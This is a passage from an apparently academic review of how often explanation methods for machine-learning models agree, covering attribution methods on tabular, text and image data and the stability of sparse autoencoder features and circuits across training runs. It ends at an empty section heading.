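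Rank agreement on COMPAS fell as k increased. Chance can't explain the drop, because the chance level is 1/7 for every k. The methods must have matched more often at the top of the ranking than further down, which is reassuring for someone who reads only the first feature or two.

Chance helps explain why rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS. The chance level is 1/20 on German Credit, which has 20 features, and 1/7 on COMPAS, which has 7. Krishna and colleagues suggest much the same reason, that more features allow more possible rankings. In a follow-up, they used rank correlation and pairwise agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features, and saw no drastic change between datasets with 7 and 128 features. This supports their explanation, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

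On news text, they set k to 11, about a quarter of the roughly 44 words in an average text. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. A score of 0.1 means that about one of the 11 top words has the same position in both explanations. This is poor agreement, but random rankings would average only 0.02.

Two random rankings of the words in a 44-word text have an expected feature agreement of 0.25 on their top 11 words. For a 20-word text, this rises to 0.55. Gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61 on the news texts, which is much better evidence of similarity than 0.71 would be on COMPAS, where random rankings also average 0.71.

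### Words, pixels and regions

Agreement was both highest and lowest on the photographs. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions of an image, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. Other pairs of gradient-based methods disagreed to a similar degree.

Two maps can rank an image's regions the same way but its pixels very differently. Suppose an object and its background have four pixels each. One map scores the object's pixels 8, 7, 4 and 1 and the background's 6, 5, 3 and 2. A second map scores the same pixels, in the same order, 1, 4, 7 and 8 for the object and 2, 3, 5 and 6 for the background. Both maps give the object a total of 20 and the background 16, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores is −0.86.

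The study does not show how much of the difference between 0.90 and 0.001 comes from granularity, because it used different methods for regions and pixels. Adding up the pixel scores of the gradient-based maps within the same regions would separate the effect of granularity from the effect of the method. The regions came from existing outlines of the objects in each photograph. If an image has only a few regions, LIME and KernelSHAP can agree almost perfectly just by ranking the main object above the background.

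Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods explain the same output, at the same granularity, before interpreting any disagreement. For text, this means deciding whether to compare tokens, words or sentences. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, combined token scores into sentence scores for two language models that summarise news articles. They found considerable disagreement between four methods, but less when they split each article into groups of related sentences and explained each group separately. Some of the increase in agreement could be due to chance, because a group has fewer sentences than the whole article, and random rankings would also agree more unless k shrinks in proportion.

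More recent evidence comes from large language models that explain their own answers. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), models decided whether two records described the same thing, scored the features behind their decision, and identified changes to the records that would reverse it. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, these changes often involved features with low scores, while Claude-4.6 was more consistent. In most configurations, agreement fell further when the models scored individual tokens, which the study attributes to the larger number of features and more thinly spread scores. The study compares two kinds of explanation from the same model, so it doesn't show whether standard attribution methods would agree on the same predictions.

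### Which methods disagree most

On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient disagreed with gradient times input. On news text, however, the gradient and gradient times input were one of the pairs that agreed better. Two methods that agree on one task therefore may not agree on another.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues tested this with many more models in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023). They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on AG News, changing only the random starting weights, and kept those with nearly the best accuracy. For each network, they ranked the ten pairs of five attribution methods by similarity. No pair disagreed strongly on every dataset and metric. They set k to about a quarter of the features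 on every dataset, so chance feature agreement was always close to 0.25 and did not distort the comparison.

The ranking of the pairs also varied between networks trained on the same data. For feature agreement, the average Kendall correlation between two networks' rankings was between 0.63 and 0.67. These averages are probably too high, because Müller and colleagues included only statistically significant correlations. With ten items to rank, that excludes nearly all correlations between −0.5 and 0.5.

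Which methods appeared to agree also depended on the metric. On the breast cancer data, the gradient and Integrated Gradients were the second most similar pair by straight-line distance, but typically the least similar pair by feature agreement. One likely reason is that LIME and KernelSHAP sometimes produced much larger scores than the gradient-based methods, so any two gradient-based methods would look close by comparison. This supports the data scientists' reluctance to compare raw scores from different methods.

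Agreement follows a clearer pattern among methods that score training examples instead of input features. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 such methods for language models. Methods of the same type, such as two based on gradient similarity or two based on shared words, mostly agreed, but methods of different types were not reliable substitutes for each other.

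### Comparing a method with itself

Random rankings give a lower reference point for agreement, and repeated runs of the same method give an upper one. If two runs of KernelSHAP disagree about the top features, KernelSHAP can't be expected to agree closely with LIME. In Müller and colleagues' news experiments, two KernelSHAP explanations of the same prediction were still 0.95 apart on average with 300 samples, compared with 0.01 for LIME. A distance of 0.95 is large for scores that should add up to a change in probability of at most 1.

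Such noise might partly explain why KernelSHAP's average rank correlation with the other methods on news text was only 0.11 in the 2022 study, while LIME's was 0.27. However, Krishna and colleagues used 500 samples and found that adding more made little difference.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report two runs of SHAP that shared none of their top three features, although both explained the same confident prediction for one applicant in the German Credit data. Their version of the data has 16 features, so two random rankings would also share none of their top three about 51% of the time. As a baseline, they compare repeated runs with rankings made by partly shuffling a common order. This baseline is more demanding than fully random rankings, because the partly shuffled rankings still resemble each other.

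### What practitioners do about disagreement

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online survey with 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for a COMPAS model. Participants judged the explanations to be mostly or completely in disagreement in 68% of responses. This figure doesn't show how common disagreement is, because the researchers selected the examples. The main text describes them as chosen for high disagreement, but an appendix says they were chosen for the highest rank correlation, so it is unclear whether the selection raised or lowered the figure.

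The responses suggest that the metrics capture something people notice. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad thought they agreed at least to some extent, and everyone who compared the gradient with Integrated Gradients thought they disagreed. Agreement as measured by the metrics had also been higher for the first pair than for the second.

When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases instead of choosing one of the two explanations. They chose KernelSHAP most often, in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input least often, in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date rather than the explanations shown. Another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, which favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

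The survey also asked how people handled disagreements in their own work. Only 14 people had encountered disagreement, and Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of them (86%) used a personal rule of thumb or had no clear way to decide. Seven relied on rules such as picking a favourite method or the one that was easiest to implement, and five had no answer. The remaining two proposed using another metric, such as fidelity to the model.

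## When agreement or disagreement says nothing about correctness

Some researchers evaluate a method by how well its scores agree with those of established methods, and treat a low correlation as evidence against it. This practice became common in language research through a dispute over attention weights.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this mainly on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. Across the datasets, the average Kendall correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention weights and leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44.

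Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for different weights that gave the same output. For one negative film review, the network had put a large weight on "waste", but a set of weights that emphasised "was" gave the same output. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so highlighting either one is misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation results convincing but reject the argument from alternative weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with its other layers, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the weights they inserted. A second set of weights also shows only that more than one explanation is possible. The average review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words, which the network reduces to a single number, so many weightings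 can give the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments had mixed results. When they forced the network to weight every position equally, its F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on a task about diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. If a network hardly needs its attention weights, they can't explain much about its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with those weights and 0.863 with equal weights. With weights from a model trained to attend to different words, it scored only 0.700. On a task about anaemia, however, such alternative weights did as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931). This second test also can't show that the BiLSTM relied on the words it weighted heavily, only that those words help another network predict the label.

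The correlation results, which both sides accept, need careful reading too. Jain and Wallace also tried a network that processes each word separately and then takes an average using the attention weights. Its attention weights correlated much better with gradients, at 0.48 to 0.84. But they held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, which in this network makes the slope for word t equal to

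αₜ × sₜ

where αₜ is the word's attention weight and sₜ is how strongly the output responds to the word's own representation. They were comparing αₜ with a product that contains αₜ. Attention really does scale each word's influence in this network, but the correlation is not independent confirmation of that.

In a BiLSTM, attention applies to hidden states that already mix in information from the surrounding words, so a large weight at the position of "waste" need not mean that the word itself had a large effect. Jain and Wallace acknowledge, citing Feng and colleagues, that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not enough to interpret a model, but each has a definite meaning. The low correlation with leave-one-out shows only that attention weights are a poor guide to what happens when someone deletes a word.

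### Agreement that comes from a shared calculation

In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should use attention as an explanation when other methods were designed for that purpose. Those methods should agree with each other if they are to be the standard for judging attention.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested this on five datasets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs. They explained 500 predictions per dataset from each of three BiLSTMs and three copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Two of their methods, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, are fast approximations of Shapley values. For DistilBERT, they combined the attention weights across its layers into one score per token. The table gives the lowest and highest average Kendall correlation over the five datasets.

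| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.65–0.97 | 0.39–0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.58–0.87 | 0.45–0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.25–0.87 | 0.05–0.22 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.22–0.81 | 0.04–0.18 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.17–0.59 | 0.00–0.15 |
| Attention and any other method | 0.01–0.32 | 0.05–0.27 |

On DistilBERT, only two pairs agree even moderately, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, and they agree because the second method in each pair is based on the first. Grad-SHAP averages the results of Integrated Gradients over several baselines, and Deep-SHAP does the same with DeepLIFT. With a single shared baseline, the two methods in each pair would produce identical scores apart from sampling error. An error in how DeepLIFT passes scores back through a layer would therefore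 also appear in Deep-SHAP, and the two methods would agree on incorrect scores.

Some methods that are described differently perform the same calculation on certain networks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the value of every unit and leaves the same units switched on. The gradient is therefore constant between zero and the input, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, note that on such networks the standard version of DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also equals gradient times input. So does the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. If all four methods highlight the same feature on such a network, their agreement is no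 more evidence than one method's result.

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, left out the two built-in pairs when averaging the correlations. On DistilBERT, the remaining pairs of attribution methods had an average correlation of 0.109, while attention's average correlation with the attribution methods was 0.166. Anyone who rejects attention because it correlates poorly with these methods would have even more reason to reject the methods, since they correlate less with each other.

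Neely and colleagues reject agreement between interpretation methods as a way to evaluate them. They argue that it assumes a single ideal ranking of the words, when several rankings might be equally faithful. Rank correlation over a whole text also depends on how the methods rank words that hardly matter. In one film review, almost every method highlighted "technically", yet the average correlation between the methods was 0.01.

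### When a match is evidence

Neely and colleagues conclude that, without a known correct explanation, rank correlation only shows whether two rankings are similar. That goes slightly too far, because a match can be good evidence if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that one of ten features is the most important, and that each of two methods picks it out with probability p. When a method is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the other nine, regardless of what the other method chose. The probability that a match is right is then

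p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/9)

If each method is right 60% of the time, both are right in 36% of cases and both make the same mistake in only 1.8%. When the two methods agree, they are therefore right about 95% of the time.

If the methods share every error, they always agree, and their shared answer is right only 60% of the time. The table also covers the range between these extremes, where the methods give the same answer for a common reason in some cases and err independently in the rest.

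| Cases with a common cause | How often the methods match | How often a match is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 95% |
| 10% | 44% | 87% |
| 50% | 69% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% |

Each method has the same accuracy in every row, so a match is weaker evidence of correctness in rows where the methods match more often. Even methods with nothing in common can make the same mistake if one wrong feature is especially conspicuous, such as an object's outline in a photograph. If every wrong answer is that feature, a match is right 69% of the time, even when the methods' errors are otherwise independent.

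When two methods with independent errors choose different features, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that a given method is right falls from 60% to 39%, and the disagreement gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

To use these figures, readers need to know how accurate each method is and how often the methods make the same mistakes, and they can't infer either from the agreement rate. Two methods that match 81% of the time could each be right 90% of the time with independent errors, and a match would then almost certainly be right. They could also each be right only 60% of the time, with a shared cause giving them the same answer in 70% of cases, which would make a match right 65% of the time.

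### Correct answers that disagree

The calculation also assumes that the same feature is the correct answer for both methods. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 10), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first, and gradient times input is (3, 10), which ranks x₂ first. The rank correlation between them is −1, but both are correct. Raising x₁ by one unit has three times the effect of raising x₂ by one unit, while x₂ contributes 10 of f's current value of 13.

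Changing units can remove this disagreement without changing any prediction. If x₂ is recorded in thousands, its value becomes 0.01 and its coefficient becomes 1,000. The gradient is now (3, 1000) and gradient times input is still (3, 10), so both rank x₂ first.

Changing the baseline can also reverse the ranking of features. Integrated Gradients gives (3, 10) with a baseline of zero, but (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 9), which might be the average input. The first result breaks down the prediction itself, while the second breaks down how it differs from the prediction for the average input. A bank that wants to tell an applicant why their score is lower than average needs the second kind.

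Koenen and Wright group methods for neural networks by what their scores measure:

- The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to each feature.
- Gradient times input and LRP measure contributions relative to a fixed reference, usually zero.
- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measure contributions relative to a baseline that the user chooses.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP measure contributions relative to the average prediction.

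One study tested the methods on artificial data where the outcome was a sum of separate feature effects, so each feature's true contribution was known. It correlated each feature's attributions with its true contributions over 1,000 test cases. With the numerical features centred on zero, most methods that measure contributions did well on linear effects, though gradient times input was less reliable on nonlinear ones. The gradient and SmoothGrad did badly throughout.

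In another simulation, only half of the 20 features affected the outcome, and the task was to identify them. When the effects were linear, the gradient now did this almost perfectly, and several methods that had measured contributions accurately did worse. A feature with a large coefficient contributes almost nothing when its value is close to the baseline, but its gradient stays large. The gradient is therefore good for finding which features a roughly linear model uses, but poor for measuring how much each one contributed to a single prediction.

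Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement comes mainly from different baselines, and that their results contradict the disagreement problem that Krishna and colleagues described. But they followed one feature across many cases, whereas Krishna and colleagues compared the features within a single case. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 9) lowers the score of x₂ by 9 in every case. The two sets of scores for x₂ therefore correlate perfectly across cases, but the ranking of the two features at (1, 10) reverses, so someone who reads one explanation at a time still faces the disagreement.

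Their simulations also left out interactions between features. Methods can divide an interaction differently even when they use the same baseline, as they did for "very good", so differences in baseline can't explain all disagreement.

Explanations can also disagree because they cover regions of different sizes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) cites a framework by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) that treats LIME, SHAP and the common gradient-based methods as different local approximations of the same function. For f = x² at x = 1, the slope of 2 is right for tiny changes, while the average slope of 1 is right for the whole distance from 0 to 1.

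### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share assumptions. These include the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the path from the baseline to the input, and how the methods generate altered inputs. Once two methods explain the same output at the same granularity, Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing these assumptions, then checking each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps. They consider a disagreement substantive only if it remains after these checks.

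The checks are sensible, but the principle is too strict. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from zero give identical scores if the model's slope is constant between zero and the input, so when their scores differ, the slope must change within that range. Similarly, leave-one-out and Shapley values disagree about "very good" only because the two words interact.

Disagreement can also be a sign of a faulty calculation, as it may have been in the DistilBERT experiments. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, but their correlation never rose above 0.18. Neely and colleagues say this shows that the methods are not interchangeable, not that they are wrong. But if both used the same baselines and the same definition of a missing word, they were estimating the same quantities, and two good estimates should be similar. A ten-word sentence has only 1,024 subsets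 of words, so researchers could compute the exact Shapley values for short texts and see which approximation is closer.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by changing the model. They trained small networks on three tabular datasets to predict accurately and, at the same time, to make the gradient agree with Integrated Gradients. Their published training objective is

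(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × [μ × Spearman + (1 − μ) × Pearson]

where the two correlations compare the explanations, λ sets how much agreement matters, and μ divides that weight between ranks and raw scores. Training minimises this quantity, so the formula as printed would reward low correlations. Agreement rose in the experiments, so the code presumably uses the correlations with a minus sign.

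On California housing data, with λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the training objective. Random rankings would score 50%. On electricity data, the increase in agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

To test whether the explanations had become uninformative, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often at least one of them ranked among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of cases after normal training and 9.1% after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on a bank's marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. They conclude that consensus training does not corrupt the explanations.

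The test can detect explanations that have become random, but it doesn't check the order of the real features. An explanation that listed the real features in the same arbitrary order for every input would get a perfect score, because its top five would never include a random column. A network can also overfit to the random columns, in which case an explanation that ranks them highly is correct. Consensus training may therefore have produced SmoothGrad's large improvement by stopping the network from using those columns, without making SmoothGrad any better at explaining it.

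Consensus training did make the networks more linear, which could make explanations more faithful, because a list of slopes fully describes a linear model. But stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also made the networks more linear and hardly improved agreement. The example f = 3x₁ + x₂ shows that linearity doesn't guarantee agreement, since the model is linear but its gradient and gradient times input rank the features differently.

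A network could also raise agreement by relying more heavily on one feature. If the function were 30x₁ + x₂, the gradient at (1, 10) would be (30, 1) and gradient times input would be (30, 10), so both would rank x₁ first. The explanations would agree because the model had changed, without either method becoming more accurate. This is one way to satisfy the training objective, though it is unclear whether it happened in the experiments.

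Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that better agreement between methods does not in itself make a model more interpretable, but they suggest it may justify more trust in the explanations. Better agreement makes the choice of method matter less, which is useful to someone who has to pick one. But it gives no reason to trust explanations of the original network, because consensus training produces a different network. For the new network, agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the training directly rewarded that agreement.

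### Checking explanations against intuition

Neely and colleagues advise researchers and practitioners to try several methods and have people judge whether the explanations match human intuition for the task. They suggest this could be combined with diagnostic metrics. Their 2021 paper had recommended diagnostic tests without mentioning intuition.

The advice favors plausible explanations, so it would probably rule out the correct explanation of the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". The problem is worse when a model relies on cues that people can't interpret, such as the scattered pixels that were enough for the CIFAR-10 networks. Anyone following the advice would then reject every faithful explanation because it would look wrong.

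Neely and colleagues' argument against agreement as a test of correctness also applies to human intuition. They note that people may not be able to say how important each word is, especially when two words together create a contradiction between sentences. If people can't rank the words, they can't reliably judge a ranking by intuition.

Human trust is another separate standard. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether showing people attention weights increased their trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks where the weights correlate well with feature importance. They conclude that attention can't be used as an explanation, even in these favourable cases. Their experiments measure the effect of explanations on people, so they don't show whether the attention weights were faithful, and an unfaithful explanation might have increased trust more.

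Intuition is a reasonable guide for choosing an explanation that is meant to help someone do a task. Neely and colleagues give the example of a moderator who reviews a post after a model has removed it as misinformation. An explanation that highlights a doubtful claim saves time for the moderator, who can check the claim whether or not the model relied on it. But if the model removed the post because of the author's dialect, an explanation chosen because it matches the moderator's intuition would probably hide this.

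## Stability and agreement for internal features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network by what happens inside it rather than by which words or pixels mattered. Researchers rarely know the correct explanation here either, so they check whether an explanation recurs when they change the random seed, the data or the method.

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its activations, and a single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the whole list h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

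h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here, "features" means the autoencoder's directions d, not parts of the input. Each z measures how active a feature is. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping nearly every z at zero. TopK autoencoders do this by keeping only the k largest values, and older ReLU versions penalise the sum of the values. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, often using a language model to do so.

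A circuit is a small set of a network's components, or of the connections (edges) between them, that is thought to carry out one behaviour. To score an edge, researchers run the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, replace the edge's signal with its value from the corrupted prompt, and record how much the output changes. Doing this for every edge is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the change by multiplying the difference between the two signals by the gradient. EAP-IG instead uses the gradient averaged along a path between the two prompts. The two methods apply gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, respectively, to internal signals, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. The edges with the highest scores form the circuit.

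### Autoencoders trained with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed for the initial weights. Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which is the d in the formula. They counted a feature as shared if matching by either direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

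Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. Chance agreement, which inflated some of the metrics for attributions, is not a concern here. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, so the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.15.

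Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. Earlier studies had reported greater stability. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust to the seed, based on two seeds. Some earlier work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features shared, but it used smaller ReLU autoencoders, and ReLU autoencoders also overlapped more than TopK ones in Paulo and Belrose's tests.

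Unshared features tended to have less accurate descriptions, but some had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who trained only that other autoencoder could have missed the citation feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

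### The case for a consistency standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency between training runs should be an essential test of an autoencoder. Researchers could then reuse their labels for features, and other groups could reproduce their findings. Their measure, PW-MCC, uses the same kind of pairing but averages the similarities instead of applying a threshold:

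PW-MCC = (1/m) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

where d′ᵢ is the partner of dᵢ in the other dictionary. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features reached about 0.80 across three runs.

This average is not directly comparable with the 42% above, which is the proportion of features that count as shared. An average similarity of 0.65 could mean that half of the pairs have a similarity of 1.0 and the rest 0.3, so that half of the features count as shared, or that every pair has a similarity of 0.65, so that none do. But the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the average similarity was 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so the overall average was below 0.72. Song and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, a different location in the network and the training settings that gave the highest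 PW-MCC, so their 0.80 shows what careful tuning can achieve. They also found TopK more consistent than ReLU, the opposite of Paulo and Belrose's result on GPT-2.

The average also obscures a large difference in similarity between the most frequently active features (0.96) and the rarest (0.51). Similar directions usually had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10, giving an average of 8.28 to the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.71 to those with the least similar.

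Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK autoencoders. If every activation is a sum of exactly k features, reconstruction is perfect, and no two sparse combinations give the same activation, a suitable set of examples determines the dictionary up to order and scale. But the theorem's set contains

k × C(m, k)²

examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. For their smallest simulation, with 16 features and three active at a time, this is 940,800 examples, and they used 50,000. With 32 active features out of 16,384, it is more than 10²⁰⁰. The theorem makes consistency plausible but can't guarantee it for a real language model.

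Another simulation shows how dictionaries can be accurate but inconsistent between runs. The data had 80 true features and the autoencoder had room for 160. The best-matching learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to spare capacity, because several learned features can match the same true one well. The comparison with the true features also scored only the 80 best-matching learned features, while PW-MCC included all 160, so the other 80 could vary between runs without lowering the similarity to the true features.

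Meaningless features can also score high on stability. A fixed dictionary of random directions used in every run would have a PW-MCC of exactly 1, just as a constant heatmap is perfectly stable. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used a single seed for its whole Gemma Scope collection of autoencoders, so a published study that successfully matched features across layers may owe part of its success to the shared starting point. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that features often stay close to their random initial directions during training, which makes this explanation more likely.

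### Different features for the same activations

Two dictionaries can have no features in common and still describe the same activations perfectly. Suppose each activation is a list of four numbers. Dictionary A has the features (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, one for each position. Dictionary B has the features ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). Every feature in A has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every feature in B, so no feature counts as shared.

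| Activation | Active features in A | Active features in B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | one, with strength 3 | four, each with strength 1.5 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | four, each with strength 2 | one, with strength 4 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, but A represents the first more sparsely and B the second. If the model produces both kinds of activation equally often, we have no reason to call either dictionary the correct one, and the random seed may determine which one training finds.

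In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, about 75% did. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

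The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them hardly affected either, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. Descriptions of the unstable features also concerned spelling more often than meaning, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features.

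Individual unstable features did not recur, but the region of activation space they covered did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders often describe the same region with different sets of directions, as A and B do. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the dimension of the whole space, so it would also contain about 60% of the variance of random directions. Overlap between regions is evidence of shared structure only to the extent that it exceeds this level.

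*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that autoencoders can behave alike without learning reproducible features. Low overlap between two dictionaries therefore rules out the claim that a single run has found the only set of features that fits, but it doesn't show whether either dictionary is wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting the features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

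### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the stability of circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B for three behaviours: identifying the indirect object of a sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date with a later year. They created 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random, with replacement, from the original data, ran EAP-IG on each, and compared the circuits' edges using the Jaccard index.

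The average index was 0.56. At that value, two circuits of the same size share about 72% of their edges, far more than random circuits would in a network with many thousands of edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8, or about 89% of edges shared, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. They infer that the mechanism is less sensitive to changes in wording than to sampling. But new datasets of the same size should produce about as much sampling noise as resampled ones, so the datasets may have differed in size. The average for paraphrasing also leaves out the verb task.

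Changing the settings had a larger effect. The next table covers seven versions of EAP on the instruction-tuned Llama model. It compares six of the circuits with the most central one and shows how often a circuit's output differed from the whole model's.

| Task | Edges per circuit | Jaccard index with the central circuit | Output differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 10–33 | 0.09–0.57 | 19–41% |
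| Indirect object | 3–12 | 0.07–1.00 | 69–82% |
| Verb agreement | 16–25 | 0.53–0.96 | 73–76% |

On the year task, one circuit with 10 edges and another with 28 had only three edges in common, but both differed from the model in about 20% of cases. This resembles the beer review that had three separate sufficient sets of words, but with internal edges instead of words. The verb circuits agreed much better with each other but reproduced the model's output far less often. The error rates are not strictly comparable between tasks, because some tasks allow more possible answers, but high agreement didn't ensure accurate circuits.

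The Jaccard index can also exaggerate disagreement. The lowest figure for the year task reflects a real difference, but the highest, 0.57, comes from comparing a 16-edge circuit with a 28-edge circuit that contains all 16 of those edges.

Some of the variation comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact edge scores for GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a typical error of 10%. An error of that size can move borderline edges in or out of a circuit without affecting the most important ones, but the Jaccard index counts both kinds equally.

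More data will not help if several circuits are equally good. Suppose a model has two pathways that share no edges, and either one alone produces the right answer. Each pathway is then a sufficient circuit. Deleting either one leaves the output unchanged, so leave-one-out would score both at zero. Méloux and colleagues note that unstable circuits are consistent with this non-uniqueness but don't prove it, since noise can also make circuits unstable.

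Changing the settings can also change what is being measured. Replacing a signal with its value from a corrupted prompt measures something different from replacing it with its average value, just as Integrated Gradients gives different correct answers for different baselines. Two of the indirect-object circuits had the same edges, but one differed from the model in 69% of cases and the other in 82%, presumably because the two settings replaced the missing edges differently.

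### High scores on random transformers

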